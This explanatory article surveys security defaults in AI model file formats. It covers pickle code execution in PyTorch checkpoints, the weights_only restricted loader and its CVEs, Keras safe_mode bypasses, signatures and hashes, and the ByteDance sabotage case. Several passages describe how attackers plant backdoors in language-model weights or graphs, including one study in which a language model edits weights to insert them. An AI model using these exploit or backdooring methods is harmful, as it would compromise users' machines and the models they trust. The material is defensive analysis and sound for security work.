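# Security defaults in AI model file and checkpoint formats

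## What a model file contains and what can protect it

An AI model file holds a trained model, or enough of one for other software to rebuild it. Developers publish these files on hosting sites, the largest being the Hugging Face Hub, and other people download and run them. The safety of running a downloaded file depends a good deal on defaults, meaning what happens when the person opening it sets no options.

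By default, not much protects someone who loads a model file. The common formats have no built-in signature or encryption. Some have no checksum, others make it optional, and software that could verify a checksum does not always do so. For years, the standard loading functions also ran whatever code a model file's author had put in it. Some of these gaps exist for compatibility with older files and programs, some come from a wish for speed or simplicity, and some are software bugs.

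### What is in the file

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and software stores them as arrays called tensors. Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, has about 2.8 billion weights. To run, a model also needs an architecture, the program that combines the weights with the input in the right order. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model. It often includes training state, such as that of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), so that training can resume.

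Serialization turns a model in memory into bytes in a file, and loading turns those bytes back into a working model. Loading a plain list of numbers is close to copying it. But many programs save Python objects, and to rebuild an object the loader may have to find a function by name and call it. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, works this way. A pickle file is a small program that runs when the file is loaded.

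Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the file formats of five popular machine-learning frameworks, the libraries that people use to build and run models. They separate what a file contains from how it represents its contents. A self-contained file is enough to restore the whole model, while a weights-only file needs the architecture from somewhere else. A code-based format stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and a data-based format describes the model in a fixed schema, for instance in JSON, a text format for structured data. These distinctions are independent of each other, so all four combinations occur:

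| | Data-based | Code-based |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | safetensors; TensorFlow training checkpoints | PyTorch weights saved with pickle |
| Whole model | Keras `.keras` files; TensorFlow SavedModel; ONNX | PyTorch models saved whole with pickle |

PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras are frameworks. Safetensors is Hugging Face's format for weights, and ONNX is a format for moving models between frameworks. The PyTorch entry in the top row is easy to get wrong. A checkpoint that holds only weights can still run code, because PyTorch stores it with pickle.

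Sources disagree about the security of data-based files that describe a whole model. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) calls SavedModel inherently more secure than pickle. SavedModel stores the computation graph, the full list of operations the model performs, together with the parameters. Digregorio and colleagues say the format allows arbitrary code execution by design, and they note that TensorFlow's own developers call it insecure for untrusted models. These descriptions can both be true. SavedModel files cannot call arbitrary Python functions, but a graph is still a program, and earlier research found TensorFlow operations that an attacker can abuse to reach files and the network.

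A data-based format does not guarantee safety. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two tools whose security claims rest on JSON-based formats, and each one allowed code execution. Google's security team told them that "models are code". The risk seems to depend on how many different things a file can make its loader do. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks formats on this basis. Safetensors needs very few operations because it encodes only weight values, while pickle permits nearly any. But because safetensors leaves out the architecture, the user must get that code elsewhere, and if it comes from a stranger, the same risk returns.

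### The attacker

The attacker considered here can publish a model file, replace one or send one to a victim, but has no prior access to the victim's machine. Digregorio and colleagues assume the same attacker and add that the attacker cannot change the victim's settings or loading options. Defaults matter so much under this condition because, unless the victim changes the options, the default determines what the attacker's file may do.

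An attacker can pass the file off as a legitimate model on a public site, or share it with the victim privately by email or cloud storage. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models. They also cite Protect AI, a security company, which had counted 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models as of April 2025. The second figure is probably a poor guide to the number of real attacks, since scanners also flag harmless files. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PickleScan, a different scanner that Hugging Face uses, and found that it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models.

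Attackers also differ in what they want. Most research on loading model files concerns attackers who want to run commands on the victim's computer. Kellas and colleagues, for example, treat altered weights as a separate threat that needs its own defenses. This section also covers them, because an attacker may want to change how the model behaves without attacking the computer. In a theft, the victim is the publisher, and the thief only needs a readable copy of the file.

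### Four protections

Safe loading stops code execution. Either the format cannot express a function call, or the loader permits only the calls on an approved list, called an allowlist. Safe loading does not check whether the numbers in the file are the right ones.

A checksum is a short number computed from the data, used to detect accidental damage from causes such as a disk fault or a broken download. The program that writes the file stores the checksum, and the loader can recompute it and compare the two. A checksum does not protect against an attacker, who can alter the data and then recompute the checksum to match.

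Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures can detect deliberate changes to a file. A hash such as SHA-256 acts as a fingerprint of the file, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is infeasible. Comparing hashes exposes any alteration, provided that the user gets the expected value through a channel the attacker does not control. An attacker who controls both the file and the hash posted next to it can make them match. A signature solves this problem if the user knows which public key to trust. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, so an attacker without that key cannot sign as the publisher. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and that its bytes have not changed since.

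Encryption protects a model file against theft by scrambling its contents so that only someone with the key can read them. On its own, it doesn't show who made the file or what the model will do.

An experiment on Phi-2 shows why none of these can replace another. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of the model's parameters, or around 5,600 numbers, so that a trigger in the input made the model produce a fixed marker word. Finding the changes took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary reference prompts, the altered model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at every position tested. Eight prompts is a small sample, and the marker was harmless, but the alteration could go unnoticed in casual use.

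If an attacker saves those altered weights as a safetensors file, the file loads without running any code because it contains only numbers. Its checksum matches because the attacker computed it after making the change. If the attacker signs the file under their own name, that signature is also valid. Encrypting the file would keep its contents private, but the weights would still be altered. A hash or signature from Microsoft would reveal the change, but only to a user who checked. A correctly signed pickle file can also run hostile code when someone loads it, because the signature identifies the signer but doesn't limit what the file does.

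Signatures also cannot help when the model was already malicious when it was signed. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a verifier that checks a signed list of hashes before loading. In an end-to-end test, the verifier accepted the original checkpoint, rejected a backdoored one, and identified exactly the six altered tensors. The paper states that the verifier does not detect malicious files signed at the source. Planting a backdoor may not require a specialist. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a general-purpose language model received another model's weights and a plain-language instruction, and returned edited weights. Some of the successful backdoors needed very few changes.

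A hash protects only the bytes it covers, and people can easily hash the wrong part of a model file. *ShadowLogic* (2025) puts a backdoor in the computation graph of an ONNX file without changing the weights, so a hash of the weights still matches. The paper recommends hashing or signing the full graph as well.

People sometimes run a different file from the one that was signed. Many use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is usually made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to re-create the file bit for bit under their protocol. The problem was missing information more than the mathematics of the conversion. After Liu and Tsai supplied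 two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the per-tensor recipe, they exactly re-created seven of eight quantized files from four repositories. The third party could sign the quantized file, but the signature would only prove who made it, because a dishonest converter could also validly sign a backdoored copy.

### Where a default sits, and what breaks when it changes

A format's specification can itself set a security default. The documentation of *safetensors 0.6.2* describes a file as eight bytes for the size of a header, a JSON header that describes the tensors, and then the values. This layout leaves no room for executable code, and it includes no checksum or signature. However, C2PA, a provenance standard designed mainly for photographs, video and other media, lets a publisher put a signed manifest into a file's metadata. According to *c2pa-ml 0.2.0*, a software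 library for this purpose, the standard now covers safetensors and ONNX but specifies no method for GGUF. The manifest is optional, and the usual software can still load a model that has one. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) published in January, does not list any model format as embeddable, so support for model files is probably recent.

The program that writes the file sets defaults too, since it picks the format and decides whether to compute an optional checksum. The loader also sets defaults. For example, the manual page for PyTorch's *torch.load* lists restricted loading as the current default but still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

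Hosting sites can add protection without changing the format. NVIDIA signs every model that it hosts in its NGC catalog. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and users have to install a separate library and run the check themselves. A signature only protects users if it is verified, so signing by default at the hosting site may achieve little while loaders skip the check by default.

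Changing a format, or the format that a program writes by default, tends to make new files unreadable in old software. For example, if a publisher encrypts an entire safetensors file, existing readers cannot locate any tensors because the first eight bytes, which normally give the header's size, are scrambled. Users also can't read only the parts they need straight from disk. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for an encrypted format based on safetensors, attributes some of the fastest loading methods to the separation of header and data.

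Adding a signature need not break compatibility. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has defined a detached signature for models, stored in a separate file. Users can verify the model without anyone modifying or repackaging it, and old software can ignore the extra file. Compatibility is therefore a weak explanation for the absence of signatures, though it may explain other defaults.

Backward compatibility is a much better explanation for permissive loaders. Making a loader stricter breaks old files in new software. PyTorch acknowledged this in the title of *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice that announced restricted loading as the new default ("BC" stands for backward compatibility). Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that the restricted loader refuses. Users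 had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users. Flair, a language-processing library, does so because its own models would not load otherwise.

Hosting sites face the same pressure, because refusing an old format would cut off programs that still depend on it. When a publisher converts a model to safetensors, the pickle copy often stays online for older software. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues later found pickle in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The samples differ, so the drop does not measure how fast pickle is disappearing across the site, but it suggests that the case for permissive loading now rests mostly on existing files.

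## PyTorch checkpoints and the change to restricted loading

PyTorch is the main framework for developing models, and Kellas and colleagues give that as one reason pickle remains so common. PyTorch's saving function, `torch.save`, uses pickle by default. Until January 2025, its loading function, `torch.load`, by default ran whatever code a pickle file contained. PyTorch then restricted the default, and some old files stopped loading.

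### How a file of weights can run commands

Since version 1.6, `torch.save` has written a ZIP archive. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains that the archive stores the raw numbers in a folder called `data` and the pickled object, without the numbers, in a separate file called `data.pkl`. In a typical checkpoint that object is a state dict, a Python dictionary that maps the name of each set of weights to a tensor. The danger in loading a checkpoint comes from `data.pkl`, which describes how to put the numbers back together, and not from the numbers themselves.

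Python's pickle module runs that file on a simple virtual machine, the Pickle Machine. The machine reads one instruction at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the newest item first. Most instructions only put a number, a string or an empty list on the stack, or combine items already there. But GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL import a function or class by name, REDUCE calls a function, NEWOBJ creates an object of a given class, and BUILD changes an object's attributes.

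Pickle has these instructions because copying values is not enough to rebuild every object. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments for it. When a program saves an object of that class, pickle calls the method and writes the function's name and arguments into the file. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a toy tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk, with a file name as the argument. Loading such a tensor goes like this:

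1. An import instruction supplies the function's name. The machine imports the function and puts it on the stack.
2. Other instructions put the file name on the stack and wrap it up as a set of arguments.
3. REDUCE takes the arguments off the stack, calls the function with them, and leaves the resulting tensor in the function's place.
4. A STOP instruction ends the program, and the loader returns the object on top of the stack.

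The ordinary Pickle Machine does not check whether the function it imports has anything to do with tensors. If an attacker supplies the name of a function that runs shell commands, with a command as its argument, the machine will import and call it. The attacker can write these instructions directly into the file, without needing a class with a suitable `__reduce__` method. Security researchers have publicly warned about this since 2011.

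A malicious PyTorch checkpoint can run commands while it is being loaded, before the user runs the model. Rapid7, a security company, found malicious PyTorch files uploaded to Hugging Face from a suspicious account. Loading one with `torch.load` ran shell commands that downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer.

An attacker can also inject code that changes the model in memory as it loads. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes this technique, called Sleepy Pickle. The code can patch some of the weights to plant a backdoor, or replace the model object's methods to tamper with its inputs and outputs. As with the ONNX backdoor in *ShadowLogic*, the stored weights can stay unchanged, so checking a hash of the weights alone would not detect the attack.

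### From an option to the default

Pickle spread because it comes with Python and can save almost any Python object. Compatibility probably had little to do with the original choice, but it became a reason to keep pickle once people had published many pickle files.

PyTorch 1.13, released in late 2022, added a `weights_only` option to `torch.load`. Setting it to true replaced the ordinary loader with a restricted one. The option was off by default, so it protected only people who turned it on. From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that the default would change. The change reached the nightly builds, which are daily development versions, in November 2024 and the stable release with version 2.6 on January 29, 2025. In its release post, PyTorch (2025) called the new default an important security improvement.

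More than two years passed between PyTorch adding the safer option and making it the default. Compatibility seems the best explanation for the delay. The November announcement mostly lists what would stop working and how to fix it, and it recommends TorchFix, a tool that finds calls to `torch.load` with no explicit setting. PyTorch expected the change only to "incrementally improve the safety of torch.load".

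The new default applies only when the program does not pass its own pickle module to `torch.load`. Code that passes one keeps its old behavior unless its author also asks for the restriction.

### What the restricted loader permits

The restricted loader is PyTorch's own, more limited version of the Pickle Machine. An older version of its source code, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, shows how it handles each risky instruction.

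When the file contains an import instruction, the loader looks the name up in a fixed table instead of importing it, and stops with an error if the name is missing. The table holds PyTorch's tensor, storage and number types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few containers such as Python's ordered dictionary. Before REDUCE calls a function, the loader checks again that the function comes from the table. Unless the user has approved other classes, NEWOBJ works only for PyTorch's `Parameter` class, and BUILD only for tensors, parameters and ordered dictionaries. The loader also stops with an error at any instruction it does not implement.

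State dicts made of plain tensors load as before, but models pickled whole now fail to load. Many files that contain NumPy arrays or customized tensor types also fail unless the user gives further permission. PyTorch's documentation recommends saving the state dict instead of the whole model "for compatibility reasons", so developers who followed that advice were mostly unaffected by the security change.

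When a file fails to load, the user gets an error message with two workarounds. The user can load the file again with `weights_only` set to `False`. According to the message, this will probably work but can let the file run arbitrary code, so the user should do it only with a file from a trusted source. The user can instead add the missing function or class to the allowlist, either for the rest of the program with `add_safe_globals` or for one block of code with `safe_globals`.

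Turning the option off takes one word of code but removes the protection entirely. Extending the allowlist keeps most of the protection, but the user then has to judge whether a function is harmless with any arguments the file's author might choose. Approving a class can also mean trusting its code, because if the class has its own method for restoring its state, the loader calls that method with data from the file. Few people who download a model can judge this well.

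PyTorch supplies a function that lists the unapproved names in a checkpoint before loading. The function reads the checkpoint's instructions without running them, so it misses types that are created only during loading, such as some NumPy number types. A user who has approved everything on the list can therefore still get an error. For an old checkpoint that contains a whole model, the documentation recommends setting `weights_only` to false.

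Two environment variables let people change the loading behavior of programs they cannot edit. One forces restricted loading everywhere, so an administrator can override a library author's choice to turn it off, but the library's models may then fail to load. The other restores unrestricted loading, but only where the code leaves the option unset.

### The ByteDance case

When PyTorch announced the change, it cited a recent attack by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. According to the announcement, the intern had attacked training on a large cluster by putting code-execution exploits into model checkpoints, "among other things". News reports confirm that an intern sabotaged training at ByteDance, but they give much weaker support for the claim about checkpoints.

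ByteDance confirmed the sabotage in October 2024. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that the company had dismissed the intern in August for interfering with its commercial technology team's model training. ByteDance said that rumors of 8,000 affected graphics processors and tens of millions of dollars in losses were "seriously exaggerated", and that its commercial projects and large models had not been harmed.

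Wu (2024) cites a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern exploited a vulnerability in Hugging Face to put destructive code into shared models. The report could be describing a malicious pickle file, but it is too vague to be sure. In a fact check from the same week, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, Lv attributes the story to online rumor and separates it from what ByteDance had confirmed.

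The closest match to PyTorch's wording is in an anonymous GitHub statement by people who claimed to be the intern's former coworkers, translated in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. One of the statement's five accusations is that he opened a login backdoor "through checkpoint" so that attacks would start automatically. It also accuses him of altering the cluster's copy of PyTorch, killing other people's experiments, and changing colleagues' model weights.

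In October 2026, the former intern, Tian Keyu, said in a podcast interview that he had used a program to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times over some ten days, but he denied "poisoning" anything (杨, 2026, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*). Within hours, former colleagues published a long technical account that alleges nearly five months of sabotage, from March to July 2024. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) reports that five of them signed it and that they accuse him of altering PyTorch's source code, adding noise to the weights of a text model and replacing random seeds, so that the damage looked like chance failures.

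iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the public profiles of three named witnesses. Two of them were joint first authors of one of the projects that he allegedly disrupted, which lends the document some credibility. But Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that it remains one side's account, and he had not publicly answered its details by mid-October.

The courts have not settled the technical question either. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reported that ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The first court treated the matter as a breach of contract and awarded 500,000 yuan. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

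The case is therefore weak evidence for the new default. If the checkpoint charge is true, restricted loading might have blocked one of the intern's methods. It would not have prevented altered weights or killed jobs, and someone who can edit the cluster's copy of PyTorch can also edit the loader. The trojans that Rapid7 found on Hugging Face are better evidence, because the attacker had no access to the victim's machine and depended on `torch.load` to run the file's code.

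### Projects that turned the restriction off

A library built on PyTorch often calls `torch.load` for its users. Its maintainers then decide whether the restriction applies, and many users never see the option. When version 2.6 broke the loading of existing models, the quickest fix was to restore the old behavior. In March 2025, gimdonghui (2025) wrote a two-line patch for Coqui TTS, a speech-synthesis library, that makes both calls to `torch.load` pass `weights_only=False`. The reason given in the patch's title is "PyTorch 2.6+ compatibility".

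Flair's maintainers made the same choice. One of the affected models, which finds names in English text, had over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues reviewed its operations and the library's code by hand and concluded that the model was harmless. But if someone replaces the file with a malicious one, a user who loads it through Flair has no restricted loader and must rely on the hosting site's scanner.

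Kellas and colleagues found this problem in 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories in their March 2025 survey of Hugging Face. The survey covered 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, of which 4,553 had pickle as their only model format. The researchers took the 1,500 most popular of these and listed every function and class that the files import. The process failed for 74 repositories, leaving a sample of 1,426.

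The 219 repositories with a refused file needed only 36 distinct functions and classes missing from PyTorch's allowlist, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. PyTorch could in principle address this by approving the most common ones, but each addition would have to be safe with any arguments, since every file that anyone loads could then call it.

New pickle files also keep appearing next to models in safer formats. The developers of the language models Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 publish them as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions with an added pickle file containing the settings of the training run. No older software needs these files, so they are probably there because the training program writes them.

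### PickleBall and policies for each library

PyTorch uses the same allowlist for every model, so a longer list lets more models load but is less safe. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to avoid this tradeoff by giving each library its own list. They reasoned that a harmless model file needs only the functions that rebuild its class of model, and that these can be found in the library's source code.

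PickleBall first analyzes the library's code without running it. It starts from the class of the model the user expects to load, finds the types of all its attributes, then the types of their attributes, and so on. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall also records the function the method returns. The resulting policy has one list of everything a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call.

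A replacement for the pickle module then enforces the policy during loading. If a file imports something that is not on the list, the loader puts an inert placeholder on the stack and continues. It raises an error only if something later tries to use the placeholder. This is useful because checkpoints often contain leftover training data, such as data about the optimizer, that isn't needed for predictions. Placeholders also protect against delayed attacks, in which a file plants a forbidden function in the model object for the user's program to call later.

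The test set had 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%) and gave the same predictions with them as the ordinary loader. PyTorch's restricted loader managed 157 (62.3%). Where the difference comes from is clearer by library:

| Library | Benign models tested | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
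| Flair (language processing) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (image recognition) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (image recognition) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| The other 12 libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |

PyTorch's restricted loader failed on every model from four libraries and on none from the rest. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many models each library contributed, and YOLOv11 alone supplied a fifth of the sample. They are also a poor guide to pickle files in general, because Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that define their own model classes or extend standard ones, and a fixed allowlist is most likely to fail on those. This may be why the loader refused 37.7% of the models in this sample, while only 15.4% of the repositories in the survey had a file it would refuse.

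Most of PickleBall's failures were with the YOLO models, whose files refer to the same library code by inconsistent names. One PyAnnote model failed because it needed a class from an earlier version of the library. The maintainers had kept an empty version of the class so that old files would load, but nothing else in the code used it, so PickleBall's analysis left it out.

PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader both blocked all 84 malicious models. Two scanners had found 82 of these on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues wrote the other two to evade scanners. None of the 84 was designed to defeat PickleBall, so the result doesn't show how it would fare against an attack that was. PickleBall's policies also permit more than benign models use. They allowed 61 to 64 callable functions and at least 767 imports per library, while the benign models from any one library used at most 11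 functions and 63 imports. An attacker might be able to chain permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

The policies are fast enough to use in practice. Enforcing one added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading, and generating one took 14 seconds. However, the analysis needed small manual edits to the source code of five of the 16 libraries. To protect people who never think about loading options, library maintainers would have to generate a policy with each release and enable it by default. These maintainers now often pass `weights_only=False` when files fail to load.

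### Flaws in the restricted loader

An allowlist works only if the loader enforces it correctly. In April 2025, the researcher Ji'an Zhou reported that a model file could run commands even with `weights_only` set to true. Zhou noted in the advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, that PyTorch's security documentation had treated this setting as safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected.

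The flaw seems to have been outside the allowlist. `torch.load` also accepted TorchScript files, an older PyTorch format that stores a model's program along with its weights, and passed them to a separate function, `torch.jit.load`, which the restrictions did not cover. PyTorch stopped doing this under restricted loading in version 2.6, the same release that changed the default.

The flaw affected the careful minority of users who had turned the restriction on and may have relied on it to load files from strangers. It added no risk for people who used the old default, since any pickle file could already run code on their machines.

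Zhou found a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, in how the restricted loader handles pickle instructions. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), published in January, rates it 8.8 and describes two missing checks. The loader did not check that SETITEM and SETITEMS, the instructions that store dictionary entries, were operating on a dictionary. In the older source code, the instructions that append to a list first check for a list, but SETITEM and SETITEMS have no matching check. The loader also failed to compare the declared size of a block of numbers with the amount of data in the archive. A hostile file could use these gaps to corrupt the program's memory and then perhaps run code. PyTorch fixed both in version 2.10.

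The restriction still made attacks harder, because corrupting memory in a way that runs an attacker's code is much harder than naming a function in an ordinary pickle. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of the flaw as of January 30, 2026, and rated its potential technical impact as total (assessment included in GCVE, 2026).

Other loaders in PyTorch have their own problems. Version 2.6 introduced the PT2 archive, a package format for compiled models. In March 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) recorded an unsafe-loading flaw in version 2.10's pt2-handling code. An attacker needs local access to exploit it, but an exploit was already public, and PyTorch had not responded when the entry was written. The flaw lies outside `weights_only`, and users who know that `torch.load` is now restricted could easily assume that the rest of PyTorch is too.

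PyTorch's current documentation makes weaker claims than the documentation that Zhou criticized. It describes `weights_only` as narrowing the opportunities for remote code execution and lists what the option does not guarantee. A file can still cause a denial of service, for example by making the program crash or run out of memory. PyTorch tries to prevent memory corruption during loading but warns that it may still be possible. A file that loads without error can also cause problems later. The documentation gives the example of two tensors that a program combines into a sparse tensor, which stores only the nonzero values and their positions. If the positions are false, the program may read or write outside the tensor's memory.

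### Users who cannot upgrade

All these fixes came in new versions of PyTorch, but many programs depend on an old one. In a 2025 thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who could not move to version 2.6 asked how to backport the fix for CVE-2025-32434 (apply it to the older code). They had copied ten changes from the newer version and got a series of errors from the loading tests. The reply was that a backport made little sense for such an old version, and that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which nobody should do anyway.

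That answer is consistent with PyTorch's general warning, but it is little help to people whose work involves downloading models. The restricted loader has changed so much between versions that a single fix is hard to backport to older ones. Users have to either upgrade, which may break other code, or stop opening files from strangers.

Linux distributions face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because they keep one version of a program for years and normally add only security fixes. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the packages for two releases, trixie and bookworm, as still vulnerable to the memory flaw. Trixie has PyTorch 2.6.0, where restricted loading is the default but has the flaw. Bookworm has 1.13.1, where restricted loading is off unless the user asks for it. Debian fixed the flaw in its newer packages. For the two older releases, it classed the flaw as a "minor issue", despite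 its severity of 8.8, and planned no separate security advisory.

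## Keras safe mode and the older HDF5 format

Keras is a library for building neural networks and the usual high-level interface to TensorFlow. Its loading function, `load_model`, has a `safe_mode` setting that is on by default and blocks certain code stored in model files. Until version 3.11.3, released in 2025, the setting had no effect on files in Keras's older HDF5 format, so loading one with `safe_mode=True` could still run a stranger's code.

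Keras turned safe mode on by default as soon as it introduced the setting, but did not apply it to the older HDF5 format. PyTorch kept its permissive default for years so that old checkpoints would load.

### Two formats and a layer that can hold code

The older format puts a whole model in one file ending in `.h5` or `.hdf5`. HDF5 is a general format for large numerical arrays. According to TensorFlow's *tf.keras.saving.save_model*, HDF5 was the default for saving Keras models in TensorFlow 1, and TensorFlow 2 replaced it with SavedModel. Keras 3 still opens `.h5` files, with a warning that the format is legacy.

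Keras now recommends the `.keras` format, which first appeared in version 2.11. Kovelamudi and Chollet describe it in *Save, serialize, and export models* as a ZIP archive with three main parts. `config.json` lists the model's layers and how they connect, an HDF5 file holds the weights, and a small metadata file records details such as the Keras version. The newer format therefore still contains HDF5, and some of the 2026 flaws come from that.

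The JSON file describes each part of the model by name. The entry for a regularizer, which discourages large weights during training, gives a module (`keras.regularizers`), a class in that module (`L1`) and the number to pass to it. The loader uses this entry to find the class and build the object. If the developer wrote a custom class, the file stores its name but not its code, so the user has to supply the code separately.

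Lambda layers are an exception. They let a developer turn any Python function into a layer, for instance to do a small calculation that Keras has no ready-made layer for. When Keras saves the model, it stores the function's bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python runs. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, points out in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) that an attacker could add such a layer to a popular model and redistribute it.

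Keras introduced `safe_mode` in version 2.13. When the setting is on and a `.keras` file contains a Lambda layer with stored bytecode, loading stops with an error. According to the error message, users can turn the setting off if they trust the model's source. Keras documented the setting only as a way to "disallow unsafe lambda deserialization", and only for the newer format, which is much narrower protection than the name "safe mode" suggests.

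### When the JSON names a function

Before 2025, `safe_mode` and the `.keras` format had no public vulnerability records, but this was weak evidence that they were safe. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras had fixed at least one related problem in January 2025 without publishing an advisory. The loader had allowed pickle data in `.npz` files, a little-used alternative to HDF5 for storing weights. Someone had reported the problem to a bug bounty site almost a year earlier, but the site appears to have rejected the report.

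The first recorded bypass, CVE-2025-1550, became public in March 2025. The `config.json` file is supposed to name layers, but an attacker could name almost any Python function instead, including one that runs system commands. The loader imported the function, made no checks beyond identifying it as a function, and treated it as a layer. The attacker could supply the function's arguments in the part of the JSON that describes each layer's inputs. Keras connects a model's layers while rebuilding it, so the function ran during loading. Because the file contained no bytecode, `safe_mode` did not block it.

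Keras fixed this in version 3.9 with an allowlist that required objects named in the JSON to come from Keras itself or one of three related packages. But some of Keras's own functions are dangerous if an attacker can choose the arguments.

OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, CVE-2025-8747, found by Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of containing bytecode. Polkovnichenko's layer referred to a Keras utility that downloads files, and specified the address to download from and where to save the file. When a victim loaded the model, the utility could overwrite files on their computer. An attacker could gain remote access by placing a login key in the right folder. Safe mode didn't block the layer because the file contained no code of its own, and the allowlist permitted the function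 because it was part of Keras.

CVE-2025-9906 let attackers use the same gap to turn off safe mode itself. When the model was loaded, a malicious `config.json` could call the Keras function that disables safe mode, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute. A Lambda layer later in the same archive could then run its bytecode. Digregorio and colleagues reported the flaw.

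Keras responded by requiring anything named in the JSON to be a type of object that Keras is designed to save. It also put several internal utilities on a denylist, which protects users only from dangerous functions that someone has already noticed. Polkovnichenko had suggested auditing Keras for such functions, and two options that would depend less on finding them all: a setting to reject every Lambda layer, and a user-defined list of functions that Lambda layers may call.

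### How a JSON description can amount to code

A Keras loader builds objects from the JSON it reads. An entry gives a module, an object in that module and the settings to build it with, which is much the same information that a pickle file supplies when it makes the Pickle Machine import and call a function. People tend to think of JSON formats as safer than pickle because a program can read a JSON file without running anything in it, but loading a Keras model involves more than reading the file.

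Digregorio and colleagues found the same problem in Skops, which saves models made with scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning. Before loading a model, the user can ask for a list of the types in the file that Skops does not trust, and must approve them or loading fails. In two flaws, the part of the JSON that Skops checked differed from the part it used:

- In CVE-2025-54412, Skops checked a module name and a function name together, and then ignored the module name. It always took the function from Python's `operator` module, which includes a function that calls other functions. A name that looked like part of scikit-learn could therefore stand for something quite different.
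- In CVE-2025-54413, Skops checked an object's stated type but not which of the object's attributes the file asked for. An attacker could move from one attribute to another until they reached the built-in Python functions that execute code.

Skops fixed both flaws in version 0.12.0. Even a careful review of the list would not have protected users from either attack, because the list's description was misleading.

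Even with these flaws, JSON is less dangerous than pickle, because a loader can read a whole JSON description and reject it before acting on any of it. JSON also causes little trouble when models have a fixed structure. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, can save a model as JSON without executable code because the library already contains the code for the architecture. This is harder for Keras, whose users invent new architectures and expect one file to restore them.

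### A setting that did nothing for old files

CVE-2025-9905 let models saved in the older HDF5 format bypass Keras's `safe_mode`. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) explains that `load_model` passed any file whose name ended in `.h5` or `.hdf5` to a separate legacy loader, along with some of the user's options but not `safe_mode`. The legacy loader placed no restrictions on Lambda layers, so an attacker could put ordinary Python code in one and it would run when someone loaded the model.

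The attacker chooses the format of a malicious file, so people who saved all their own work as `.keras` were no safer when they opened an `.h5` file from someone else. Users who read the legacy warning would not have learned from it that `safe_mode` had no effect on `.h5` files.

NVD's *CVE-2025-9905 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that Keras 3 supports `.h5` files for backward compatibility, which is why the legacy loader exists. But old files without Lambda layers would have loaded just as well with the safe mode check in place, so its absence looks more like an omission than a compatibility measure.

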